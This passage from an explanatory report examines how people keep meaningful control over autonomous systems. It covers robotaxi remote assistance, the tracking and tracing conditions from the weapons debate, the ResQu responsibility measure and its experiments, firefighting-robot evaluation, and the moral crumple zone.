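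One team's experience in DARPA's underground exploration contest, which allowed each team one supervisor, suggests why the supervisor still needs ways to intervene. According to *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021), the team had designed its robots to need very little human input, but at the first event the supervisor noticed that they sometimes reported the wrong kinds of objects in the wrong places. The team found that quick human intervention helped in some situations. The supervisor's workload grew substantially as the fleet became larger and more complex, but improvements to the interface later reduced it.

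### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have brought this arrangement onto public streets. When a car meets a situation it can't interpret confidently, it contacts a remote assistant. For example, a car that reaches a row of traffic cones might send the assistant its camera images and the question "Is the lane closed?" The assistant answers or suggests a way around the cones, and the car controls its own steering and braking.

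Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, says its assistants offer advice and support but do not steer or drive the car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The car can reject their suggestions, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). This reverses the roles in level 3 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer makes a suggestion that the person may ignore.

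Remote assistance differs from remote driving mainly in what happens when the connection is slow or fails. A remote driver controls the car directly, so a one-second delay means braking a second late. With remote assistance, the car keeps monitoring the road and can brake for a pedestrian while the assistant is still assessing a row of traffic cones. One assistant can also serve many cars, because each needs help only occasionally, while a remote driver can handle only one car at a time (a fan-out of 1).

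Waymo has a separate response team in the United States that could move a stopped car, though the company says it has never done so on American roads. Tesla, by contrast, told a senator that its staff occasionally drive cars remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, for example to get one out of a dangerous position, according to techyes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* (2026).

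### How many cars each assistant covers

Waymo (2026) disclosed in February that it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, including the response team, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The number of cars on the road per assistant must be lower, because some cars will be parked or charging at any moment.

Few other companies have published comparable figures. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked Waymo and six other companies about their remote assistance, including how often people intervened, and reported in March that practices varied widely and that the companies had been far from open about them. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026) says that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles and have since relaxed the rule. It is a commentary, not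 an official source, so the ratio is only a rough comparison.

Waymo's cars probably handle the vast majority of situations without human input, as Human Progress concludes from the company's ratio, since nobody could drive 43 cars at once. But only the number of requests for help would show how often a ride depends on a person's answer. Waymo reports over 400,000 rides a week, and 70 people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work, so each hour of an assistant's time covers about 34 rides. If a request took one minute, every ride could include one and the assistants would still be busy less than 60% of the time.

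### When the traffic lights failed in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that this is right. By its account, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but they sent so many requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

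Waymo's assistants work as a pool, so if two cars in different cities happen to need help at the same time, two different people can answer. A pool is much less useful when one cause affects hundreds of cars, as in the smoke-filled building but on a larger scale. Suppose 70 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, and 700 cars ask at once. The assistants can answer 140 requests a minute, so the last car waits about five minutes. Meanwhile, new requests arrive from cars that have reached another dead traffic light.

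Stopping to wait also became more harmful as more cars did it, because several taxis stopped at the same junction can block a fire engine. Testing this fallback on a single car will not reveal the problem.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it operated on a smaller scale, and that it would give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross with less hesitation. That should shorten the queue of requests, and it is probably sensible for a rule as simple as a four-way stop. But it also removes a human check, and a growing company will face the same pressure over every other kind of request its cars send. The alternatives are to employ enough people for the worst hour, most of whom would have little to do on an ordinary day, or to take cars off the road before the queue gets too long.

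## What makes human control meaningful

Suppose a remote assistant with a long queue of waiting cars glances at a picture of a dead traffic light and clicks "yes". She has approved the car's decision, but may have had no better basis for it than the car did. Campaigners had a similar worry about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention, and they called for "meaningful human control". The phrase has since come to mean control strong enough that a system responds to human reasons and others can properly hold a person responsible for what it does.

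### Why a button is not enough

The British campaign group Article 36 made early use of the phrase "meaningful human control" in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper criticising the British government's policy. The government had told Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had written that letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step". The ministry thought this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed what the law requires.

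Both statements can be true if "human control" only means that somebody sets up the mission. Article 36 pointed out that a person always sets some of the parameters, even for a fully autonomous weapon, so a rule that asked for nothing more would exclude nothing. The group proposed three requirements for every attack:

- **Information:** the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason the system suggested a target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects.
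- **Action:** a person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability:** the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

A veto fails the second requirement because the attack goes ahead if nobody does anything. Requiring a person to press a button can meet the second requirement and still fail the first. Article 36 (2015) told members of parliament that control had to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs her to. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, made this one of the two premises of meaningful human control. The other is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control at all.

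Article 36 wanted human control over individual attacks. One attack may include several targets, but the group held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need fresh consideration. Similarly, a firefighter using the rescue robot makes a decision about a particular shelf when she looks at it and tells the robot to pull it, but not when she tells the robot in the morning to pull any shelf it meets that day.

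### Tracking and tracing

These requirements specify what an operator should have but don't explain why having it amounts to control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) looked for an explanation in the philosophy of free will, where philosophers have long debated when someone is responsible for an action.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of guidance control, which requires that an action come from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man with agoraphobia may see someone in the street who needs help and know that he should go out, but be unable to, so his behaviour doesn't respond to a reason he accepts. After brainwashing, a person may respond to reasons very well, but the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat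 a machine as part of the process through which people decide and act, and from this they derive two conditions for human control over it.

The first condition is tracking. The system has to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts those reasons depend on. The firefighter sends in the robot to find people, so it should stop and report if there is a child under the blanket, and move on if there isn't. If her reasons change, for example because the floor becomes unsafe and she now wants everyone out, the robot's behaviour has to change too.

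Good results don't prove that a system tracks anything relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies in photographs without error, but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf. To catch this kind of failure, they borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and ask what the system would have done if the facts had been different. A person detector that learned from pictures of people lying on beds might pass every test in a bedroom but miss a child on a kitchen floor.

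No detector responds correctly every time, and the two philosophers accept that designers have to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. Tracking also depends on who is using the system. The philosophers imagine a fuel gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than there is. The gauge tracks the fuel for a crew that knows the error and can allow for it, but not for a new crew that is unaware of it.

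The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that other people may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. This person need not be the operator, or be in control when something goes wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car when it crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink when she knew she would drive. Similarly, a fire chief who knowingly sends the robot into a building where its radio won't work may be responsible for what it does after the link fails.

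### Cases that meet only one condition

Suppose the fire chief knows that the robot's detector often misses people under blankets. He has no other robot and no crew to spare, so he sends it in anyway and accepts responsibility for the result. This meets the tracing condition and makes it easier to hold him responsible, since he understands both the machine and his own position. It fails the tracking condition, because when the detector misses a child under a blanket, the child's presence makes no difference to what the robot does.

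Now suppose the detector works well in every kind of building the fire service deals with. The engineers who built it know its limits but believe the fire service is responsible for how it is used. The firefighter accepts that she is responsible, but she has had only an hour's training and thinks the robot can see through walls. The robot tracks her reasons, but nobody meets the tracing condition, which requires someone who both understands the robot and accepts responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers and military commanders. The robot may work well for years, but nobody is well placed to notice when it is about to enter a building it can't handle.

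A system can also meet both conditions and still do something terrible. In another of their cases, a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it in an unlawful attack because she wants the military advantage. The weapon responds to her reasons and she understands what she is doing, so the weapon is under meaningful human control and she is guilty. On this account, control makes it possible to identify who is to blame and gives people who want to prevent harm a chance to do so.

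### Properties and principles for designers

An engineer needs to know what "respond to relevant human reasons" involves before programming a robot to do it. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties to help. The group, from Delft University of Technology, includes David Abbink, who defended haptic shared control in the debate about cars. The second column of the table applies each property to the rescue robot.

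| Property | Example for the rescue robot |
|---|---|
| The system has an explicit domain of morally loaded situations in which it ought to operate | The fire service states that the robot may move furniture but may not drag an injured person |
| People and machines have appropriate representations that are compatible with each other | When the robot marks a room as searched, the firefighter knows whether that includes under the bed |
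| A person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system | If she answers for a missed child, she had the time, the view and the power to send the robot back |
| Explicit links connect the machine's actions with people who are aware of their moral responsibility | The records show who approved pulling the shelf and who set the detector's threshold |

The first property extends an idea from the car industry, where manufacturers state the conditions in which automated driving should work, such as road type and weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to state what a system ought to do as well as what it can do, because some possible uses are unacceptable, such as injuring somebody with a hammer.

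The third property applies closely to the crash in Tempe. Uber's operator had full authority over the car, but supervising reliable automation had weakened her ability to use that authority. Uber should have expected that some operators would be unable to fulfill the responsibility it gave her.

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviewed work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare and derived nine principles from it. Two of these are tracking and tracing themselves. The others are to:

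- distinguish proximal control, by people close to the operation, from distal control, by designers, regulators and society
- examine the whole system, including its organisation and rules
- use the concept both to design new systems and to evaluate existing ones
- keep updating the machine and the people who use it
- involve a broad range of stakeholders
- be explicit about what the person and the machine each do when they share or trade control
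- build in redundancy

Updating can also be distal or proximal. If the rescue robot misses a child, the manufacturer may change the detector, which is a distal update. The firefighter may also learn from the same search to send the robot back to rooms with bunk beds, which is a proximal update. Calvert notes that redundancy was not part of the original theory but adds it because some failures would be catastrophic.

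Both lists are useful for finding gaps in a design. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues brainstormed theirs from the two conditions, and Calvert synthesized earlier writing. Neither list came from an experiment, and we don't know whether engineers who follow them build systems that people control better.

### Five patterns of control

van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, approach the problem from the human side. They argue that control is meaningful only if people have enough mental capacity to spare for it and the machine behaves predictably enough where they use it. The demands on the person depend on when she exercises control and what she controls, so they describe five patterns.

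| Pattern | What people do | What they need | Military example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | One person directs or supervises the machine as it acts | Awareness of the situation, including its ethical and legal side | A small reconnaissance drone |
| Distributed real-time | A team does this together | A complete picture between them, though each may have only part of it | The Reaper drone and its crew |
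| Prior | A person gives exact instructions beforehand | The ability to anticipate what the machine will meet | The Harpy, which searches for a particular type of radar signal and attacks its source |
| Goal-based | A person sets a goal and the machine chooses the actions | Anticipation, and an understanding of how the machine turns goals into actions | Fictional drones that hunt people using photographs of their faces |
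| Human–machine teaming | People and machines coordinate during the job | Justified trust in each other's abilities and behaviour | Two soldiers and two robots searching a house |

The later patterns suit jobs where radio links are poor, events move too fast or there are too many machines, but they are harder to design and test, and van Diggelen and colleagues want a compelling reason before anyone uses them. They think the face-hunting drones are not under meaningful human control, because the operator could not predict what the drones would do around bystanders or people who look alike. They also consider the fifth pattern infeasible for now, because machines show only elementary teamwork.

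Prior control shows how the two preconditions work together. In one example, a person plans a drone's route over a village so that it avoids sacred buildings. If the village is as she imagined, she has controlled the flight, even though she does nothing during it. If the drone comes across a funeral procession she didn't foresee, she loses control, even though the drone follows her instructions perfectly. The Harpy's designers limited its search to two hours partly so that the user has to predict the situation only that far ahead. A burning building can change completely in ten minutes, so a fire service could rely on prior instructions only for very short periods or for decisions the fire won't affect.

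Scholars disagree about how close to the action a person has to be for control to be meaningful. Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell hold that somebody must make a decision near the time of each attack. Mark Roorda argues that no operator need take part in the attack, provided that commanders have followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before deploying the autonomous weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can be in control from a distance and in advance, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well trained its operators are. Requiring a general to assess all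 this doesn't ensure that the general is able to.

### The five control schemes compared

Designers can also use the tracking and tracing conditions to compare the main ways of dividing control between a person and a robot. The table shows the different way each scheme could undermine these conditions.

| Scheme | With the rescue robot | Threat to tracking | Threat to tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed allocation | Designers assign the driving and detection to the robot before any fire | The division can't change when the stairs are missing | The firefighter may lose the skill and knowledge she needs to understand the robot |
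| Traded control | The robot drives, then hands over at a broken staircase | If she isn't ready, nobody's reasons guide the robot | She may not realise that she is now in charge |
| Shared control | Software blends her steering with the robot's | The blend can go where neither was steering, such as into a beam | She may be unable to tell which part of a movement was hers |
| Interdependent team | The robot measures the shelf's tilt and she decides whether to pull it | The robot stops only for the problems that its designers foresaw | She may assume that the robot has checked something that it hasn't |
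| One person, many robots | She sends five robots to search a floor | Robots wait, or carry on with orders that no longer make sense | She answers for actions that she never saw |

Traded control threatens tracking most during the handover. Blending threatens tracing more or less continuously because, unlike with haptic control, the firefighter can't feel the robot's contribution. Supervising many robots makes both conditions harder to meet because it uses up the spare attention that van Diggelen and colleagues require. Interdependent teamwork looks strongest because its designers have to ask what the firefighter needs to know before each decision. But a careful designer could do the same for any of the other schemes, so this apparent advantage comes partly from the comparison itself.

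Asking the firefighter for approval more often can leave her with less control, even though it seems the obvious remedy for most of these threats. Suppose each of her five robots asks every 30 seconds. She receives ten requests a minute and has six seconds for each, if she does nothing else. If each robot asks only before it pulls something heavy or gives up on a room, and does so once every five minutes, she receives one request a minute and has ten times as long to think about it. With six seconds, she would probably say yes whether or not the shelf was holding up the ceiling, so neither her answer nor the robot's action would depend on that fact.

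Adding people can strengthen or weaken human control. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that the more controllers there are, and the more varied their roles, the harder it is to identify one who is responsible. But removing people can also reduce control, as when Uber removed the second operator from its test cars. Another person helps most by doing a separate job, such as handling the radio, and least by giving a second approval to the same decision.

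A system can sometimes be under meaningful human control without anyone needing to intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that can't deal safely with cyclists could remain under such control if the city gave it a separate lane. The lane would keep the car out of situations in which it fails to respond to human reasons, without changing its abilities or requiring anything more of its passenger. Similarly, a fire service could use its robot only in types of building where it has tested the detector.

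### Whether the concept is too vague

Critics have long complained that nobody knows exactly what meaningful human control means. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), attributes part of the confusion to people dropping the words "over individual attacks" as the phrase spread. Some then took it to mean control over weapon systems, and others control over critical functions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues list further complaints, including that the concept ignores the context of operations and gives designers no concrete guidance.

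Roff and Moyes reply that the concept was open on purpose. They treat the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that governments still have to agree on a definition, and they consider where to draw the line a political decision. That is a sensible way to begin a negotiation, but engineers need more detail. The tracking and tracing conditions provide some of it, since they explain why a rushed "yes" isn't control. They don't specify how reliable a detector must be or how much the firefighter has to understand, so some researchers have turned to numerical measures.

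Calvert goes further and considers the concept's breadth a strength, because it can cover everything from a driver's training to a regulator's rules. Mary Cummings argued in 2019 that people make mistakes when they work with automation, and that where machines do a task better, authorities should certify the machines instead of insisting on human control. Calvert replies that certification is itself part of meaningful human control, since a person certifies the machine. But this reply also shows a drawback of the concept's breadth, because if a certificate from years ago counts as control, it is hard to name a lawful product that nobody controls. The reply also leaves open Cummings's main question, whether a human check improves the outcome.

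### Whose reasons count

People can have different reasons for wanting a robot to act a certain way in a burning building. A father wants it to search his daughter's room first, the fire chief wants to know whether the floor will hold his crew, and the manufacturer may want the robot to avoid damage. The robot can't follow all of these reasons at once, so it seems unable to track "human reasons" in general.

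Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this. Their definition requires only that the reasons be human. Which reasons are relevant depends on the system, the chain of command and the circumstances, so people who agree on the definition may still disagree about a particular case. They suggest that an automated car should follow society's traffic rules, and sometimes the unwritten conventions of the road, but probably not one driver's private interpretation of them. By the same logic, the robot should put the fire service's priorities ahead of the father's, even if his are reasonable.

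This answer moves the conflict to an earlier stage, when people have time to argue about it, so it is useful for a fire service to state its priorities in advance. Doing so can't resolve every conflict, because two of those priorities may conflict in a situation that nobody planned for. The robot then has to stop and ask, if there is time, or follow a default that somebody chose beforehand and is willing to defend.

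### Whether tracing lets everyone off

Tracing also has a weakness, because it requires only one suitable person anywhere in a chain that may include programmers, managers, trainers and operators. If the robot misses a child, each of them can say somebody else was responsible.

The tracing condition requires the same person to understand the system and be aware of their own responsibility, so a company can't meet it by combining an engineer's knowledge with a firefighter's sense of duty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that people in the chain are able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as to identify who is to blame afterwards. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add, as their third property, that nobody should carry more responsibility than their ability and authority allow.

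A harder case is a manufacturer that appoints one engineer who understands the robot thoroughly and accepts full responsibility, while nobody at the fire understands it at all. This meets the literal wording of the tracing condition. Van Diggelen and colleagues consider a similar defence of the face-hunting drones, in which the operator trusts the manufacturer and the certifying agency. They reject it because the operator made no moral decision, and the manufacturer and agency were too far from the event to know its context. Their stricter view seems right for a fire, where much of what matters emerges only during the search.

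Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take nearly the same position on pilots. A pilot should check beforehand whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do, and he may be responsible for a collision if he could have checked and didn't. But he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for much of what he knows, and if they failed him, they may be responsible instead. Designers therefore have a duty to make such checks possible. If the manufacturer gives the firefighter no way to test the detector in smoke before she relies on it, the manufacturer bears much of the responsibility for the child the detector misses.

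## Measuring how much control a person has

A fire service choosing between two robots may want to know which one leaves its firefighter with more control. It can check each robot against the tracking and tracing conditions, but these don't produce a number to compare. Researchers have tried to quantify control by calculating how much the outcome depends on the operator, counting how often she steps in when she should, and asking her how much control she felt she had.

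### How much of the outcome depends on the person

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of causal responsibility, which is how much a person contributes to an outcome. They distinguish it from role responsibility, the duties others hold the person accountable for. A firefighter may have a duty to check every room that a robot marks as empty, but she contributes almost nothing if she always accepts the robot's label.

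Their measure is the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know what the machine contributed:

responsibility = H(Z | machine) / H(Z)

Z is the action that the person and the machine finally take. H is entropy, which measures how uncertain a result is before anyone sees it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. To calculate entropy, we multiply each possible result's probability by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, add these up and reverse the sign. H(Z | machine) is the average uncertainty left about Z when we know everything the machine sensed, concluded and recommended. In the model, only the person can account for this remaining uncertainty.

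Suppose the rescue robot recommends either searching a room again or moving on, each equally often, and the firefighter has the final say. Without knowing the recommendation, we are as uncertain about what will happen as about a fair coin, so H(Z) is 1. If she departs from the recommendation 5% of the time, whichever it is, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.05 × log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 × log₂ 0.95 = 0.22 + 0.07 = 0.29

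Her score is therefore 0.29, or 29%. The table gives the score for other rates.

| How often she departs from the advice | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |

The score is higher than the share of decisions she changes because a few changes make every decision harder to predict. Even if we know the recommendation for a room, we can't be sure whether she will follow it.

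Douer and Meyer also predict what a perfectly rational operator would score. They use signal detection theory, which describes how well someone can tell a real signal from a false one. The measure of this ability, d′, is the distance in standard deviations between the average readings for real and false signals. They assume that the operator knows how reliable the machine is, has the same priorities as the machine, and has some evidence of her own.

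In the main example, the operator's score falls below 20% if the machine's d′ is more than double hers, and is close to 0 if it is more than three times hers. She always has the final say, but a rational person will usually follow advice that is much better than their own judgment. In the extreme case, an operator in a closed room presses a button to approve an action whenever a light comes on. She scores 0 because the light is her only information.

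### Comparing the score with people's sense of responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested these predictions on 60 students, most of them from the engineering faculty. The students played quality inspectors who accepted or rejected items, shown as rectangles on a screen. Defective items were taller on average, but the heights of good and defective items overlapped. A red or green light showed how a computer had classified each item. Students gained a point for each right answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

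Half the students had rectangles that overlapped a lot, which made these students weak inspectors. The others had an easier version. Every student worked with both a good computer, which classified 87% of items correctly, and a poor one, which classified 69% correctly. Afterwards they rated how much they had relied on the computer and whether they could have done as well without it. The last column combines these ratings on a scale where 7 is the largest contribution by the student.

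| Student | Computer | Predicted score | Measured score | Student's own rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Three of the four predictions were fairly close. The exception was the one for weak students with a good computer, who should have followed it nearly always but overestimated their own judgement. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the light. Because their higher score came with worse decisions, a fire service that tried to maximise the score could make its searches worse.

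In a second experiment, 30 students did the hard version of the task with two computers that were equally good at telling the items apart. One was set to match the students' priorities. The other flagged items so readily that it caught almost every defective item but also flagged 65% of the good ones. The model predicted a score of 12% with the first computer and 73% with the second, and the students scored 43% and 85%. A fire service could see the same effect with a detector that reports a person at the slightest warmth. The firefighter would have to judge most of the alarms herself, so she would decide more than she would with a detector that was equally good at telling people from other sources of warmth but set to match her own priorities.

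The students' ratings of their contribution closely tracked the measured scores, with a correlation of 0.94 across the six group averages from both experiments. Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their contribution quite accurately. That is a little generous, because ratings can correlate with scores without matching them. The ratings also depended more on how good the students thought the computer was than on how much they had contributed. An operator who overestimates her robot may therefore feel less responsible than she should.

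The students also learned within seconds whether each answer was right. A firefighter may not learn for hours that the robot missed somebody, so she has much less chance to learn how much to trust it.

### What the score leaves out

The score measures how independent a person's actions are of the robot's recommendations, not how good those actions are. Suppose two operators each review 1,000 recommendations, ten of which are wrong. The first checks carefully and corrects all ten errors. The second never looks at the pictures but departs from the recommendations ten times by accidentally pressing the wrong button. Both depart from the advice 1% of the time and score 0.08, although the first leaves no errors and the second leaves about twenty. An operator who tossed a coin for every room would score 1, and one who always did the opposite of what the robot recommended would score 0.

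The calculation also starts with a machine that is already at work, so it leaves out the fire chief's decision to send the robot into the building and the engineer's choice of the threshold at which the detector reports a person. These choices may affect every result, but they don't vary from one room to the next, so they add nothing to the uncertainty that the formula measures. If the robot never consults anybody, the human score is 0, even if the chief sent it in knowing that it misses people under blankets. That score is reasonable for the operator, but it doesn't mean that nobody was responsible.

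Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model also leaves out time. It can give the same score to an operator who must approve each action and one who can only veto it, because both decide whether the action happens and the model ignores how long they have to decide. The model also assumes that the behavior of the person and the machine doesn't change over time, so it doesn't fit a supervisor whose attention fades during a shift unless someone repeats the calculation at different times.

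### Counting the right interventions

In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) looked for measures suited to robots much like our example. The Rotterdam fire department already uses robots to explore and extinguish fires that are too dangerous for people. Firefighters mostly drive such robots by remote control. The researchers considered a more autonomous version that would pass moral decisions to the operator and make other decisions itself.

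A moral decision might be whether to keep a crew outside when that means leaving a victim behind. The robot could recognise these situations from features such as the number of victims, how long the fire has burned and the risk of collapse. Sometimes it would miss one and make the decision itself instead of passing it to the operator, so she would watch and take over when necessary. An evaluator could sort her responses into four groups.

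| Decision the robot has kept | Operator takes over | Operator leaves it to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Hit | Miss |
| Not moral | False alarm | Correct rejection |

If the robot wrongly keeps 20 moral decisions during training exercises and the firefighter takes over 15 of them, her hit rate is 75%. This rate would distinguish a careful operator from one who presses buttons by accident, because accidental takeovers would seldom fall on the right decisions. But a firefighter who took over everything would have a perfect hit rate, so an evaluator must also count false alarms. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that false alarms are less of a problem for human control. That is true of a single decision, but each false alarm takes time that she might need for a moral decision elsewhere.

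Evaluators also have to settle beforehand which decisions are morally sensitive. The researchers use a broad definition, under which a situation is morally sensitive if an action could affect another person's welfare, rights or values. In a burning building, that could include choosing which corridor to search first. Two evaluators who classified decisions differently could give the same firefighter very different hit rates.

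The researchers then asked five experts how to measure control in this arrangement. In discussion, they generally favoured measuring the tracing condition, partly through the operator's situation awareness and performance. An evaluator could, for example, pause a simulated fire and ask the firefighter which rooms the robot has searched. The experts also suggested that good results can help confirm that control exists, but that the degree of control depends on the reasons behind those results. A crew may rescue a child because the firefighter understood the robot's map or because the robot happened to turn left.

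Verhagen and colleagues propose measuring an operator's responses during and after a simulation, then interviewing the operator about the reasons for those responses. The plan is sensible, but it comes from a discussion among five people, which can only suggest measures. Testing whether they work would require trying them on many operators and checking whether those with high scores catch more of the robot's mistakes.

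### Feeling in control

An evaluator can also ask people how much control they felt they had. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) treats this feeling as one of three parts of meaningful human control, along with whether the team follows ethical guidelines and whether its behaviour fits the person's own moral values. The researchers explored the feeling of control with seven health professionals in a simulated pandemic.

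The professionals had to send each patient to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. Each professional first worked alone and then tried three ways of working with a computer, with 16 patients each time.

In the first arrangement, the computer gave advice and the professional made every decision. The professionals generally felt in control and strongly responsible for the patients, rating their responsibility at about 4.6 out of 5 on average. In the second, the computer handled the routine cases and passed the moral ones to the professional, who could take back any patient. The professionals valued being able to do this, but most found it hard to keep track of what the computer was doing with the beds. They rated their responsibility slightly lower, at about 4.2 on average. In the third, the computer decided everything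 and the professional could only watch. All seven professionals disliked being unable to overrule it, and they felt least responsible for the patients in this arrangement.

The professionals felt they had the most control in the first arrangement, but that feeling can mislead. Many took disagreement with the computer's advice as a sign to change their decision. They generally assumed the advice reflected what doctors would do, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best". The researchers had actually based the advice on the choices of ten non-experts. A professional who gives way whenever the computer disagrees scores 0 on Douer and Meyer's measure of control.

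The opposite happened in the third arrangement, where the professionals could influence decisions through answers they gave beforehand, but none of them experienced giving those answers as a form of control. Each professional answered questions about whether to give priority to patients because of their age, profession, gender or family situation, and the computer used the answers to adjust each patient's score. A patient with average symptoms started with 2 points, enough for the ward. Matching all four of the professional's preferences added another point, which meant intensive care if a bed was free. The answers could therefore change who received the last bed. The ResQu score would miss this influence as well, because the professionals exercised it before the first patient arrived.

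The computer could also explain its decisions, which should have helped people decide when to overrule it, but under time pressure they hardly used the explanations. One participant said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". Afterwards, people still said the explanations were useful. A designer who relied on such interviews might keep a feature that people rarely have time to use.

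Seven people are too few to establish how large any of these differences are. Everyone also tried the arrangements in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected results for the later ones. The finding about the advice is still strong evidence against relying on questionnaires alone, because experienced people felt in control while deferring to a source they had misunderstood.

### The moral crumple zone

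The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person blamed, usually the nearest operator, shields the system and the organisations behind it from blame.

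David Abbink describes how this happens in a TU Delft interview, *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023). He gives much the same cause as Bainbridge, that engineers leave the user with whatever they cannot automate. Abbink says simulation studies at Delft found that people held drivers responsible even when they knew this was unreasonable. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, researchers asked participants to rate how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were, and separately whether the driver could have taken control. Participants blamed drivers for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided.

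Appointing a supervisor may shift blame to that person. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants judged the supervisor of a supervised robot or AI more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. They judged the other people and organisations connected with the machine less responsible when it was supervised. A manufacturer could therefore benefit from having a firefighter approve a robot's decisions, even if her approval changes none of them.

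People don't always blame the nearest human. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites a study in which people judged a crash caused by automation more harshly than an equally serious one caused by a person, and put more of the blame on the automation and its designers. The risk that the nearest human becomes a crumple zone for blame depends on the case and on how investigators and the public hear about it.

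Douer and Meyer's experiments suggest how blame can exceed influence. They also asked the students whether another person using the computer "remains responsible" for the classification. Weak students with the good computer gave this an average of 4.3 out of 7, but rated their own contribution at only 2.5. Douer and Meyer rescaled the two sets of ratings and found that students judged other people much as they judged themselves. But one question asked about responsibility and the other about contribution, so the gap may also mean that students thought a person could contribute little and still be responsible. Holding somebody responsible in that case is often right if she accepted a duty and neglected it, but unfair if her job gave her no useful way to contribute.

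A low measured score does not show whether a person failed to contribute or had little to add, but comparing it with the predicted score may help. Suppose a firefighter has a measured score of 8%. If the model predicts 47% for a rational operator with her eyesight, her information and that robot, she could have contributed much more than she did. The fire service should then look at her attention, training and workload, since automation bias could produce this gap. If the prediction is also 8%, a rational operator would have accepted the robot's advice about as often as she did. Blaming her for errors she had no good reason to suspect would then put her in a moral crumple zone.

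Both scores are averages over many decisions, so even this comparison can't show who was at fault for one missed child, or for a single crash such as the one in Tempe. Someone investigating why the child was missed would still have to find out what the robot's picture showed, how long the firefighter had to look at it, and what else she was supposed to be doing at the time.

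## How weapons talks and safety law define the human role

Lawmakers have to decide in advance what part a person must play, whereas an investigator can usually ask what a firefighter saw and how long she had to look at it only after somebody has been hurt. Lawmakers can require the person to be present, for instance by making her approve each action, or to be able to control the outcome. An inspector can easily check whether somebody is sitting at the screen, but will find it much harder to check whether she has the time and knowledge to do anything useful there.

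### Sharkey's five levels of supervision

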